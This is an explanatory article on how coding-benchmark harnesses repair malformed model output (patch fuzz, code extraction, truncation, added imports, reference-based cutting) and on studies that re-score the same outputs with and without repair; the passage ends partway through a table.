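Hunks normally have three lines of context at each end, so a fuzz of 5 lets `patch` ignore all the context. The first three commands would therefore fail to apply the misquoted patch above, and the fourth would apply it to `running_sum`.

The `--3way` option of `git apply` seldom helps with a patch that a model wrote from scratch, because it relies on identifiers that git calculates from a file's contents. Wang (2024) published a model-written patch whose identifiers, `abcdef1` and `1234567`, are evidently placeholders. The patch still worked because plain `git apply` does not need them.

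The harness restores the project's files between attempts because, according to a comment in the code, a failed attempt can leave part of the patch behind and make every later command fail. If all four commands fail, the harness checks whether it could cleanly undo the patch. If it could, the changes must already be in the files, so it runs the tests. The Modal version tries only plain `git apply`, then `patch` with a fuzz of 5, so a patch that needs `--3way` could apply locally but fail on Modal.

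None of these steps recalculates the line counts in a hunk header. The patch whose header gave 12 lines instead of 4 would fail all four commands, because `patch` also stops when it runs out of lines. The present harness is therefore very tolerant of mismatched context but rejects patches with large errors in the counts. The opposite seems better, because ignoring the context can move an edit and correcting the counts cannot.

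### How often SWE-bench repaired patches in 2023

In the original procedure, if a model's patch failed to apply, Jimenez and colleagues' software removed the context lines it classified as unnecessary, recalculated the header and tried again. A patch that failed again scored zero. This procedure would have produced the right result on the miscounted patch for `running_cost`. However, removing context carries the same risk as a high fuzz. If the software had removed all three context lines, only the line number would have distinguished one `yield total` from the other.

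The researchers counted how many of the patches that applied had needed this repair. They ran each model with files found by a keyword search, and again with the files the developer's fix had changed.

| Model | Applied, files from search | Of these, repaired | Applied, right files given | Of these, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 59 (69%) | 195 | 121 (62%) |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 604 | 363 (60%) | 500 | 222 (44%) |
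| Claude 2 | 988 | 302 (31%) | 1,441 | 360 (25%) |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 1,230 | 369 (30%) | 1,532 | 378 (25%) |
| SWE-Llama 7b | 1,187 | 340 (29%) | 1,503 | 298 (20%) |

GPT-4's numbers are small partly because Jimenez and colleagues ran it on a random quarter of the tasks to save money. In a third setting, they ran it on every task and showed it little more than the lines that needed changing, and 684 of its 1,116 applied patches (61%) needed repair. They suggest that SWE-Llama needed less repair because they trained it to write patches. That fits the comparison with OpenAI's models, but Claude 2 had no such training and needed about as little repair as the larger SWE-Llama.

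The table does not show how many of the repaired patches solved their tasks, so it does not show how much repair raised the score. For GPT-4 with files from the search, repair raised the share of its 573 patches that applied from 4.5% to 14.8%, but another table in the paper shows that the model still solved no tasks.

The effect of repair on Claude 2's score when it was given the right files is very uncertain. It solved 110 tasks, or 4.8%. If repaired patches solved tasks as often as the others did, about 27 of the 110 came from repair, and the score without repair would have been about 3.6%. But repaired patches may well have done worse, since a model that writes a malformed patch may also have misunderstood the code. These models are long out of date, so their repair rates are weak evidence about current ones. Still, they show that a count of repairs is easy to mistake for a measure of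 their effect.

### Replacing a quoted passage

In the search-and-replace format, the model quotes a passage from the file and writes its replacement. The harness finds the passage and swaps in the new text, so the model doesn't have to count lines. Soni and colleagues chose this format because it can express any edit to a file, including changes to imports and constants. To make training data, they wrote scripts that converted developers' patches into the format.

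The quotation must match exactly one place in the file. If a model misquotes `total += price` as `total = total + price`, the edit fails, just as it would with `git apply`. If it quotes only `yield total`, the quotation matches two places in `totals.py`. A harness that takes the first match changes `running_sum`, while a stricter one returns an error. Adding `total += price` to the quotation makes it unique, because that line occurs only once.

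Small models often make errors even in this format. Soni and colleagues asked five open models to write tests that reproduce reported bugs, on a benchmark of 433 tasks, and recorded how often the edits applied cleanly. The rate was 18% for Llama-3.1-8B and 40% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, even though the system generated 32 candidate edits for each task and discarded those that did not apply. After training on developers' edits, both models reached about 85%.

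An edit that applies may still fail the task. After training, Gemma-3-12B's edits applied on 91% of tasks, the highest share of the five models, but its tests reproduced the bug on only 8%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's edits applied on 85% of tasks before and after training, yet its success rate rose from 10% to 14%, so training must have improved something other than the format.

### Letting an agent edit the files

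An agent can edit a project's files directly. In Harbor's *SWE-bench Verified*, which runs a human-checked subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks, the agent receives the issue and a copy of the project and edits the code, which is then tested. On SWE-bench's Bash Only leaderboard, the model has only a command line. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also provides a text editor and a tool that applies patches. With such tools, a model whose patch does not apply loses one step instead of failing the whole task.

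If the harness needs a patch, software can produce it by comparing the edited files with the originals, so the line counts and context are always correct. The instructions for Aider, a coding assistant, describe this approach, according to a copy on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The harness makes a temporary copy of the project, lets Aider edit it without asking for approval, and returns the differences once the edits have applied and the code has passed an automatic check and the project's existing tests.

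Extraction can still omit needed code or include unwanted files. Plain `git diff` leaves out new files that git is not yet tracking. If an agent moves part of its solution into a new file and the harness does not register that file first, the patch will refer to missing code and a correct solution will fail. However, if the harness registers every new file, the patch will also include any scratch scripts and temporary output the agent left behind. Plain `git diff` also shows nothing if the agent has committed its work (saved it in the project's history), so the harness should compare against the starting version.

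A harness can skip extracting a patch and run the hidden tests in the container where the agent worked. This keeps every file, but also changes that a patch would not contain, such as packages the agent installed. The same edits could then pass in the agent's container and fail in a fresh one.

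## Kinds of format repair and how each can move a score

Format repairs differ in how much they supply beyond what the model wrote, and the table orders them roughly by that amount. Recalculating the line counts in a patch and ignoring its context are both repairs, but only ignoring the context can move an edit into the wrong function.

| Repair | What the harness supplies | How it can go wrong |
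|---|---|---|
| Removing fences and prose | A decision about which text is code | It discards code or keeps prose |
| Cutting surplus output | A decision about where the answer ends | It cuts too early or too late |
| Correcting a patch's bookkeeping | Line counts or a location | It puts the edit in the wrong place |
| Content repair | Program text | It writes part of the solution |
| Repair that uses the reference solution | Information from the correct answer | It produces a result that no user could get |
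| Repair by a person or a model | Judgement, and sometimes a new solution | It fixes mistakes that the task should test |
| Keeping the best of several tries | Extra attempts | It counts luck as skill |

The order is only rough. For example, ignoring all of a patch's context can change the result more than adding `import math`. For most repairs, a useful test is whether the raw output leaves only one possible correction. If it does, the harness is restoring what the model wrote, but otherwise it has to choose between different programs.

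### Removing fences and prose

The mildest repair keeps the model's code and discards the text around it. This is straightforward if the answer contains a single fenced block. Without a fence, the harness must identify which lines are code. *CodeTransBenchmark* does this by scoring each line. It adds points for signs of code, such as a final semicolon, an indent, an operator or a keyword, and subtracts points for signs of prose, such as 5 for a bullet point and 20 for a phrase that typically opens an explanation. In `running_sum`, the line `total += num` scores above zero for its indent and its operator, while "Here is the function" would score well below zero.

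Rules like these can discard code. For example, a long Python expression may continue on a line that begins with a minus sign, which looks like a bullet point. Answers with several fenced blocks cause more trouble. If a model puts a helper function in one block and the main function in another, a harness that keeps only the first block loses code the program needs. If the second block is a corrected version of the first, the same harness tests the uncorrected version. Joining the blocks often works in Python, because a later definition of a function replaces an earlier one. A harness that tests each block separately and keeps whichever passes gives the model an extra attempt.

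### Cutting surplus output

Some models write a correct answer and then keep going, because they were trained to continue text but not taught when to stop. *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in SAFIM, a benchmark of 17,720 fill-in-the-blank tasks in four programming languages. It notes that a crude rule, such as keeping only the first line, rejects correct expressions that span several lines.

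Their method relies on the syntax tree, a structure that a parser builds from a program and that shows which statements belong to which block. When the missing piece is a block of code, the harness works as follows:

1. It places the model's output in the gap.
2. It checks that the output forms a code block, and that the surrounding code still has the same structure as in the original file.
3. If either check fails, it removes the last line of the output and checks again.
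4. It stops at the first version that passes both checks, and runs the tests on that version. If nothing is left, the answer counts as a compilation error.

Suppose the gap is the body of the loop in `running_sum`, in the file `totals.py`, and a model writes this:

```python
        total += num
        yield total

def running_mean(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) /
```

The last line is unfinished, so the parser rejects the file and the harness removes the line. That leaves the line above it opening a function with no body, so the harness removes that too. The two remaining indented lines form a block in the right place, and `running_cost` still follows as in the original file. The harness then stops removing lines, and the function passes its tests.

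For a missing expression, such as the condition in an `if` line, the harness adds the output one character at a time until the text forms a valid expression and the rest of the code has its original structure. This rule needs a safeguard against stopping too early, because in `b % 2` the `b` alone is already a valid expression.

SAFIM's method adds no program text, but it depends on every gap being a complete unit of code. If the gap were only the line `total += num` and the model also wrote `yield total`, both lines would fit the block, and the harness would keep the repeated `yield total`.

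A harness can also cut output while the model is still writing, by stopping the model when it produces a chosen piece of text. If the stopping rule is wrong, the missing text can't be recovered because the model never wrote it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. One benchmark stopped each model at its first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its output ended before the answer began. Letting the model finish and then removing the reasoning raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. If a harness saves the full output and cuts it afterwards, researchers can correct a bad rule without running the model again.

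### Correcting a patch's bookkeeping

As the `running_cost` patches showed, recalculating the line counts can give only one result, but ignoring the context can allow the edit to go in several places. In both cases the log may show only that the patch applied, so a harness should also record which correction it made.

### Adding or changing program text

Content repair changes the program itself. Chudic and Çalıklı (2026), in *Automated Test Suite Enhancement Using Large Language Models with Few-shot Prompting*, give an explicit list of such repairs. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write tests for existing Python functions and classes, so the generated code in their study consists of tests. To avoid throwing many of these away, they wrote nine rules:

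| Effect | Rules |
|---|---|
| Adds text | Import pytest, the testing tool; import the code under test; wrap bare checks in a function |
| Removes text from a test | Remove a faulty import; remove a stray `self` argument; remove a copy of the tested function from the test class |
| Deletes the whole test | Delete tests that the output limit cut short, tests with syntax errors and tests that contain only comments |

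Most of the repairs added a missing import of the code under test. Chudic and Çalıklı conclude that many failures came from "minor oversights rather than fundamental flaws", and the pass rate in one setting rose from under 1% to 81% after repair. But they had instructed the model to output only the test classes, so a model that left out the import may have been following the instruction.

Removing a copy of the tested function can lower the pass rate, because a test may pass against the model's own copy but fail against the real function. The rules that delete tests raise the pass rate if the deleted tests also drop out of the total, even though no test has improved.

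Adding an import is often safe because only one correction is possible. A program that calls `math.sqrt(x)` needs `import math`. But a bare `sqrt(x)` could come from `math` or from NumPy, a library for numerical work, and only NumPy's version accepts a list.

Bracket errors can be just as ambiguous. In one set of answers that Fetanat examined, Python could not parse 66.9% of the programs, and in almost all of these the parser met a closing bracket that matched no opening one. An example is `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`, where deleting any one of the three adjacent brackets gives the same line. But `a + b) * c` has two repairs that can give different results. If a, b and c are 1, 2 and 3, adding an opening bracket to make `(a + b) * c` gives 9, while deleting the closing one to make `a + b * c` gives 7.

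Indentation looks like pure formatting, but in Python it can change the result too. Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, list inconsistent indentation among the faults that their software cleans up before running a model's code. Suppose a model writes this:

```python
def running_sum(numbers):
    total = 0
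    for num in numbers:
        total += num
      yield total
```

The last line is indented six spaces, which matches neither the loop's body (eight) nor the function's (four), so Python can't run the file. A harness that changes the indent to eight makes a choice the model left open, and the function then yields every running total. With four spaces, it would yield only the final total and fail the tests.

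Renaming a function on MBPP corrects a fault in the task, because the prompts leave out the function name that the tests call, as Fetanat notes. When Fetanat generated new answers with the names supplied, the share of MBPP problems that the base model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 12% to 79%. If a prompt does state the name, renaming the function does something that the prompt asked the model to do.

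*CodeTransBenchmark* renames the main class of each Java program to match the name of its file, as Java requires for public classes. The harness sets the file name, so it could instead name the file after the class and leave the program as the model wrote it.

Some tools go much further, such as CATGen, a program described in *Context Matters* (2026) that generates tests for Java projects. It looks up missing imports and undefined names in the project's own code, corrects the set-up of the testing tools, and can adjust the checks a test makes. Its developers first asked the model to repair its own errors, but switched to fixed rules to make results and costs predictable. This is good engineering in a tool for programmers, but in a benchmark the model would get credit for facts that other software had found.

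### Using the reference solution

Some harnesses use information from the correct answer to decide where to cut the model's output. *Planning-Aware Code Infilling via Horizon-Length Prediction* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2024) lists the rules of several fill-in-the-blank benchmarks. RepoEval and CrossCodeLongEval cut the output to the number of lines in the reference solution. CrossCodeEval cuts at the first complete statement. SAFIM cuts according to the kind of code structure that is missing, which reveals much less about the answer than a line count.

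In the earlier example, the gap contains only `total += num`. A model that writes this line and then `yield total` fails if the harness uses its whole output, but passes if the harness cuts the output to one line to match the length of the reference. The same rule can also make correct code fail. Another model might fill the gap with two lines, `new_total = total + num` and then `total = new_total`. After the cut, `total` never changes and the function yields only zeros.

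The larger problem is that the length of the right answer isn't available when people use the model, for example when a code editor inserts its suggestion. The same objection applies to a harness that takes a function's name from the hidden tests when the prompt did not give it, although that error may be due more to the prompt than to the model.

### Repair by a person or a model

Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, had three models build a whole Python project that infers a family tree of species from their DNA. Each model went through a fixed series of 14 prompts three times. Seven of the nine resulting programs would not run, so a developer corrected them by hand.

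Because such corrections can introduce bias, Szych and Schwerk set rules in advance. The developer fixed errors that stopped the program, but corrected logic errors only if the error message made the solution easy to see. They recorded each correction and its type, and no program needed more than five corrections. Asking the models to fix their own errors would have been closer to ordinary use, but each model would have needed different prompts.

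*CodeTransBenchmark* asks the model to fix its failed program, given the compiler's message, the crash report or the failed test. One round raised the score of Codestral, a code model from the French company Mistral, from 56.3% to 70.3%. This goes beyond format repair, since the model can write a different algorithm and receives information about the tests. *CodeTransBenchmark* reasonably reports the result as a separate measure of debugging.

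A second model can also extract the answer. Berriche and colleagues use a fixed model with a fixed prompt to find and judge each answer. This carries little risk when the answer is a letter in a multiple-choice test, but when the answer is a program, the second model might correct a bug while copying the code. A simple safeguard is to accept the extracted code only if it appears word for word in the raw output.

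Grading code by reading it instead of running it can have a similar effect to format repair, because the judge may accept code that doesn't parse even though its text is unchanged. Fetanat had a larger model grade answers this way, and it approved 60.6% of one model's programs that Python could not parse.

### Keeping the best of several tries

A harness must sometimes run a task again because of a fault that has nothing to do with the model. *Beyond Pass Rate* covered 325,343 jobs, each pairing one problem with one model and one programming language, and submitted the models' programs to LeetCode, a website that tests solutions to programming problems. If a network failure, a timeout or a browser error interrupted a job, the system put it back in the queue so that the fault would not count against the model.

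However, a job could then have more than one submission, and the researchers kept the one that passed the largest share of tests. If a model solves a problem on 40% of its tries, a job with two independent submissions would count as solved 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. The size of this upward bias depends on how many jobs had several submissions. Keeping the first submission that received a verdict would remove it.

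Counting several attempts per problem, as pass@k does, can also hide badly formatted output. Fetanat compared a base model with a further-trained version whose programs were mostly invalid Python. When a judge scored the programs by reading them, the gap between the two models fell from 16.0 percentage points with one attempt per problem to 0.7 with 128. When tests scored them, it fell only from 22.3 to 15.9 points. A third of the further-trained model's answers still parsed, and one success is enough to solve a problem. Fetanat recommends reporting the share of answers that Python can parse next to any score from such a judge, which takes almost no extra work.

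### What a repair adds to the score

A repair can change a task's verdict in two ways. It can turn a failure into a pass, or a pass into a failure. Its effect on the score is therefore

repaired score − strict score = (tasks gained − tasks lost) / all tasks

Suppose a model answers 100 tasks. Under the strict rule, 40 pass, 40 run and fail, and Python cannot parse the other 20. The harness then extracts the code from the surrounding text, which makes 15 of the 20 parseable, and 9 of those pass. Extraction also breaks 2 answers that had passed, for example by dropping a helper function in a separate block, so the score is now 40 + 9 − 2 = 47. Next, the harness adds missing imports, which makes 6 more answers pass and brings the score to 53.

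| Step | Pass | Parse but fail | Do not parse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40% |
| After extraction | 47 | 48 | 5 | 47% |
| After adding imports | 53 | 42 | 5 | 53% |
| Same results, divided by the 95 answers that parse | 53 | 42 | left out | 55.8% |

The formula does not include the number of repairs. Extraction made 15 unparseable answers parseable but gained only 9 tasks. The harness also broke two working programs, which the net change of 7 does not show, so it is better to report gains and losses separately.

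The order of the steps can affect how much of the gain is credited to each. An answer wrapped in prose that also lacks an import needs both repairs. If some of the 6 tasks gained by adding imports were of this kind, adding imports first would have gained fewer than 6 and extraction more than 9, but the final score would still be 53.

### Leaving failed answers out of the total

The last row of the table contains no repair. The harness leaves out the answers it could not parse, so it divides the same 53 passes by 95 instead of 100. This adds a few points here, but it can also make a repair that gains passes appear to lower the score. On the strict results, dividing by the parseable answers gives 40/80, or 50%. After extraction, it gives 47/95, or 49.5%. The score falls despite a net gain of seven passes because extraction also brought six more failures into the total and turned two passes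 into failures.

Berriche and colleagues found an extreme case in CTI-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. One task asks for the root causes of software vulnerabilities, and the scoring leaves out answers that the software cannot parse. The software could parse only two of the 1,000 answers from Google's Gemma-4. Both were correct, so the reported score was 100%. Out of all 1,000 questions, the score was 0.2%. Neither score was a good measure of what the model knew, because the software could not parse the other 998 answers. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts, the extraction and the scoring, the model scored 70.9%.

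A related benchmark, AthenaBench, also excludes unparseable answers when scoring how well models rate the severity of a vulnerability. The exclusion affected nine of the ten models. Berriche and colleagues re-scored the same outputs, giving each unparseable answer the largest possible error, and the nine scores fell by a median of 55.9 points.

Sometimes there is a reason to leave out answers that do not run. Al-Ahmad and colleagues measured how many deliberately planted faults a set of tests detects, which cannot be measured for tests that never run. Human-written tests ran on 82 of 100 Python classes and detected 88.3% of the planted faults there. Tests from the ten model configurations detected between 90.2% and 96.2%, but each on its own selection of classes, so Al-Ahmad and colleagues warn that these figures do not show that the models' tests are better. The human-written tests also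 ran more reliably, so counting tests that did not run as zero could reverse the order. It would lower the average for the human-written tests from 88.3% to about 72%. Al-Ahmad and colleagues did count such tests as zero in one analysis, which they present separately because it mixes whether the tests run with how good they are when they do.

Leaving badly formatted answers out of a benchmark's main score lets the model partly determine which tasks count. If its formatting tends to break on long or difficult problems, the score omits the tasks it was least likely to solve.

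### Two meanings of an inflated score

A score is inflated if it is higher than the quantity it is meant to measure, so whether a score is inflated depends on what that quantity is. For coding benchmarks, there are two main candidates.

A benchmark may be meant to measure whether the model delivers usable output unaided. In the example with 100 tasks, the strict score of 40% measures this, provided that the stated format is the one the user needs. All 13 points that repair added are then inflation, including those from removing a polite opening sentence.

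The other question is whether the model can write the code. The strict score is too low by this standard, because the 9 programs that passed after extraction were correct all along, and so were the two that the harness damaged. The model wrote working programs for 49 tasks, or for 55 if a missing import is not counted as an error. The repaired score of 53% is four points too high by the first count and two points too low by the second, and the figure of 55.8% is too high by both.

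How much a missing import shows about a model's ability depends on the task. Leaving out `import math` in a beginner's exercise shows little, because the import is routine. In a large project, finding out which file provides a function can be a substantial part of the work, and a harness that adds the import does that part for the model.

### Arguments for and against repair

Gong and colleagues argue that comparing models without repair is unfair. Models are trained differently, and some have never learned to mark the end of an answer, so a strict score penalises them for a habit that a few lines of software can correct. In SAFIM, cutting surplus text raised CodeGen-16B's score from 0% to 25.9%, which is strong evidence that its strict score did not measure its programming ability.

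The argument holds when the faulty habit is separate from the skill the benchmark is meant to test. Berriche and colleagues reviewed the aims of all eight of their benchmarks and found that none was meant to test format compliance, so they chose a tolerant extraction method. The separation is less clear in fill-in-the-blank tasks, because the code has to join up with what follows and knowing where to stop is part of the task.

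Using the same repair for every model can also be unfair. *CodeTransBenchmark* tried an extraction rule that required the code to come straight after the prompt's opening fence, and two of the eight models scored zero under it.

Szych and Schwerk argue that rejecting a large program for one missing import would make the evaluation less realistic, because a programmer who received it would add the line and carry on. This is plausible for small, obvious errors, and their rule about error messages sets a sensible limit. Even after repair, none of the nine programs passed all seven tests.

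But the number of corrections matters too. One of DeepSeek's programs passed five tests, the most of any, after the developer made four corrections, while one of GPT-4.1's passed four tests without any corrections. A ranking by tests passed puts DeepSeek's program first, but a user who wanted something that ran immediately would prefer GPT-4.1's. The argument also assumes that a programmer is present, so it does not cover code that goes straight into other software.

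Ding and colleagues take the opposite view, that repair gives "an illusion of competence". They scored four models on SAFIM with and without its truncation, and removing it lowered the scores by up to 13.8% in relative terms. They also object that each benchmark's repair rule depends on knowing what kind of gap the benchmark uses, whereas a programmer may leave a gap anywhere.

The second objection is stronger. It rules out cutting an answer to the reference's line count, which no editor could do. It is weaker against SAFIM's method, because an editor can also parse the file around a gap and remove text that does not fit, at least when the gap is a complete block.

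The fall in scores is harder to interpret. When truncation makes an answer pass, the model wrote working code and then failed to stop. Truncation hides that failure, which is a real fault for anyone who uses the raw output. In Ding and colleagues' main example, however, a model calls a speech recogniser too early, so its code no longer fits what comes after the gap. They note that truncation cannot fix this. Such an answer fails with or without the repair, so the repaired score does not hide the error.

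Their own remedy supports the view that knowing when to stop is a separate skill. They trained models to predict, at each step, how much of the missing code remained to be written. Average SAFIM scores without truncation then rose by 0.5 to 2.3 points. The smallest model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, regained a little under half of what it had lost when truncation was removed.

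## Studies that score the same outputs with and without repair

The 100-task example in the previous section used invented numbers. To measure what repair does to a real model's score, researchers save the model's raw outputs and score them twice, once with repair and once without. Both scores come from the same text, so random variation in what the model writes cannot cause a difference between them.

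When the same outputs are scored with and without repair, nearly all of the difference in score is due to the repair rule. A small part can come from tests whose results vary between runs. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, rescored programs without changing their text, and 7 of 12,469 verdicts changed because tests ran into the time limit. That is too rare to matter for a whole benchmark, but in one group of 255 programs a single changed verdict moved the score from 61.6% to 61.2%.

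Re-scoring cannot show what a model would have written for a different prompt. The studies also cover a narrow range of models. Six of the eight re-scored only open models from 2023 to 2025 with at most 47 billion parameters, and none re-scored a leading model of 2026. None re-scored patches to existing projects, so they do not show how much patch repair added to the SWE-bench scores of 2023.

### Four ways to extract the same translations

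*CodeTransBenchmark* had eight open models translate short programs from Go, Java or Python into another language. The prompt showed an example, asked for the translation in a fenced block, and ended by opening the fence itself. The researchers then extracted the code from each answer in four ways:

- The first rule deletes the fence markers and keeps everything else, including any prose.
- The second also deletes text that starts with a known introductory phrase.
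- The third assumes that the model kept to the requested format. It treats the answer as the continuation of the fence in the prompt and takes the code from that block.
- The fourth, flexible extraction, scores each line as code or prose, as described earlier, and adds missing fences.

The table gives the percentage of translations that passed their tests.

| Model | Remove fences | Also remove opening phrases | Assume the requested format | Flexible extraction |
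|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 23.68 | 53.30 | 53.57 | 56.29 |
| Dolphin-Mixtral | 24.43 | 26.02 | 25.25 | 27.53 |
| Mixtral | 15.61 | 21.52 | 5.40 | 23.14 |
| Dolphin-Mistral | 21.25 | 21.25 | 21.25 | 22.71 |
| Llama 3 | 11.25 | 17.41 | 0.00 | 17.91 |
| Phi-3-mini | 8.86 | 8.86 | 0.00 | 9.75 |
| Mistral | 4.13 | 7.52 | 0.16 | 8.51 |
| Dolphin-Phi-2 | 1.93 | 2.76 | 2.98 | 3.77 |

If the harness only removes fences, Codestral comes second, just behind Dolphin-Mixtral. Under the other three rules, it scores about twice as high as Dolphin-Mixtral. More than half of Codestral's correct translations came with natural-language text, which prevented compilation unless the harness removed it. Mixtral also overtakes Dolphin-Mistral once the harness removes opening phrases. Dolphin-Phi-2 comes last under three of the rules but fifth under the rule that assumes the requested format. It passed only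 3% of its translations, but Llama 3 and Phi-3-mini scored zero because they opened with a remark about the code and the rule failed to extract the code that followed.

The gain from flexible extraction depends on which rule counts as the strict score. The third rule comes closest to the prompt, which asked for a fenced block. Compared with that rule, flexible extraction adds 2.7 points for Codestral and 17.9 for Llama 3. Compared with the first rule, it adds 32.6 points for Codestral and 6.7 for Llama 3. The reported average gain of 7.3 points, or about 53% in relative terms, uses the first rule as the baseline. Codestral accounts for more than half of that gain, and the average for the other seven models is 3.7 points.

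Each model translated each program only once, with some randomness in its output. A second run could therefore easily erase Dolphin-Mixtral's lead of less than a point under the first rule, but not Codestral's lead of almost 29 points under flexible extraction.

Even with flexible extraction, seven of the eight models failed more than 70% of their translations. For each of the seven, the most common failure was code that did not compile.

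### When the search pattern finds no fence

A repair can also lower a score. Macedo, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of the Output Format*, gave eleven open models 3,820 translation tasks in five programming languages. Their basic prompt told the models to respond with only the code, so the strict score comes from compiling each answer as written. They then scored the same answers using a regular expression (a search pattern) that keeps the text inside the first fenced block. An answer with no fenced block fails because the pattern finds nothing.

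| Model | Passed as written (%) | Answers where the pattern found a block (%) | Passed after extraction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B | 18.51 | 0.68 | 0 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 18.30 | 6.60 | 1.83 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 5.18 | 40.16 | 13.17 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.28 | 82.20 | 35.60 |
| Magicoder-S-CL 7B | 0 | 99.35 | 43.12 |
| Average of all eleven models | 4.92 | 52.58 | 20.98 |

CodeLlama 13B had the best strict score of the eleven models and the worst score after extraction. Magicoder-S-CL scored zero under strict scoring and ranked first after extraction. The extraction pattern raised the average because most models ignored the instruction and wrapped their code in fences, but it lowered the scores of the two smaller CodeLlama models because they had roughly followed the prompt.

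A harness could avoid this by using the fenced block if there is one and the whole answer otherwise. A program with fence markers almost never compiles, so extracting the block and using the whole answer should pass almost entirely different answers, and the combined rule should score close to the sum of the two. Adding the published scores gives an estimate of about 20% for CodeLlama 7B and 26% for the average model, but Macedo and colleagues did not test such a rule.

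They read samples of the answers by hand. Only about 26% of the answers to this prompt consisted entirely of code, compared with about 60% for an older prompt that did not ask for code only. The instruction may have lowered the share, although the two prompts also differed in other ways.

Macedo and colleagues also report that their method produces scores up to six times higher than direct compilation. This compares 4.92% with 31.92%, and the higher figure comes from a new prompt as well as the search pattern. Extraction alone raised the score from 4.92% to 20.98%. The new prompt also made the pattern fail on Mixtral's output. The prompt opened a code fence for the model to continue, but Mixtral usually opened another one, so the pattern captured the text between the two fences and missed the code, and Mixtral's score fell from 35.60% to zero.

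### Removing surplus code from a filled gap

Ding and colleagues scored four open base models from 2024 on SAFIM with and without truncation. Base models are trained to continue text and fill gaps but not to follow instructions.

| Model | With truncation (%) | Without (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 52.9 | 47.7 | −5.2 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 57.5 | 53.4 | −4.1 |
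| StarCoder2 7B | 59.7 | 56.5 | −3.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 63.2 | 61.4 | −1.8 |

The models rank in the same order with and without repair. The 13.8% relative drop mentioned earlier is for the smallest model on one type of gap, where its score fell 6.8 points, from 49.2% to 42.4%. The same model's average score fell by 9.9% in relative terms.

Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, can depend on truncation much more. Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg (2025), in *From Output to Evaluation*, tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, an open coding model, and then trained the models further on about a million examples of gaps in Python functions. They used the Python part of SAFIM and HumanEval Infilling, which cuts gaps into the HumanEval solutions. HumanEval Infilling has a different repair for each kind of gap:

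- For a gap of one line, the harness keeps the first line that is not blank or a comment.
- For a gap of several lines, it cuts the answer to the number of lines in the reference solution.
- For a gap that may start and end in the middle of a line, it deletes any text that repeats the code on either side.

The table gives the scores of the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, before and after these repairs.

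| Version of the model | One line | Several lines | Arbitrary gap | SAFIM average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 74.7 → 77.0 | 47.7 → 56.9 | 5.9 → 22.7 | 10.2 → 30.2 |
| After training on gaps | 94.8 → 91.4 | 76.5 → 68.7 | 37.6 → 48.0 | 48.2 → 49.3 |

Repair tripled the released model's score on SAFIM. After training, repair added about one point there and lowered the scores on gaps made of whole lines. One of Ahmad and colleagues' examples shows how repair can lower a score. A function counts the even and odd digits of a number, and the missing line is `for i in str(abs(num)):`. The trained 7B model wrote five correct lines that remove any minus sign and then start the loop. The harness kept only the first line, `if num < 0:`, so the function no longer looped over the digits.

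An average can hide this damage. Across the three kinds of gap in HumanEval Infilling, the trained 32B model averaged 69.6% without repair and 69.4% with it, even though repair lowered its score by almost 8 points on one kind of gap and raised it by more than 10 on another.

Repair also reversed the order of two released models on the same benchmark. The 14B model led the 7B model 25.0% to 23.5% without repair, but the 7B model led 30.0% to 28.8% with it. Both gaps are small, so the two models were probably about equally good at this task.

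Ahmad and colleagues recommend keeping only the repair that deletes repeated text. Unlike cutting by line count, this repair needs only the code around the gap, which a code editor also has. The repair would also delete the repeated `yield total` that SAFIM's method keeps in the `running_sum` example.

The paper's version of this repair can still break correct code. It deletes the longest piece of text that both ends the answer and begins the code after the gap, even if that is only one character. Suppose the full line is `print(abs(num))` and the gap is `abs(num)`. A correct answer ends with a closing bracket, and the code after the gap begins with one, so the harness deletes the model's bracket and the program no longer parses. Requiring a longer match, or checking whether the original answer already parses, would prevent most of these errors. The rise from 37.6% to 48.0% on arbitrary gaps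 is therefore net of any answers that the repair broke.

### Choosing a rule without looking at the scores

In all of these studies, researchers could have tried several rules and kept the one that gave the result they wanted. Zhang and colleagues had particular reason to avoid this, because their choice of rule determined whether their own training method looked better or worse than no training.

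The study tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Such a model fills in blanked-out positions in a text instead of writing from left to right, and it can blank out and refill positions it rates as unlikely. The researchers took 3,184 working Python programs from four benchmarks and changed one token (a word, number or symbol) in each so that the program failed its tests. The model had to find and correct the error. They compared three versions of the model: the original, one with ordinary further training on code, and one with the researchers' corrective training, which also teaches the model to treat wrong tokens as unlikely.

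Both trained versions had learned to write code fences from their training data and sometimes inserted them into programs they were correcting, which the original model never did. A fence inside a Python program is a syntax error, so the trained versions' raw scores fell. Nearly all of the drop was on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, because the code to be corrected there begins with a blank line and ends with two line breaks. The models could rewrite these empty positions and often put fences in them. After one round of corrections, 94.9% of the corrective version's HumanEval+ programs contained a fence, and fewer than 3% passed. On the other three benchmarks, at most 8.9% of either trained version's programs contained one.

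The researchers' repair cuts each program at the first fence marker. They justified this rule by counting fences instead of comparing scores. None of the original model's 6,368 programs contained a fence, so the rule could not remove any of its code. The researchers applied the rule to all three versions. The table gives average scores for raw programs, programs cut at the first fence, and a third rule the researchers added later.

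| Version of LLaDA-8B | Rounds | Raw (%) | Cut at first fence (%) | Delete fence lines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
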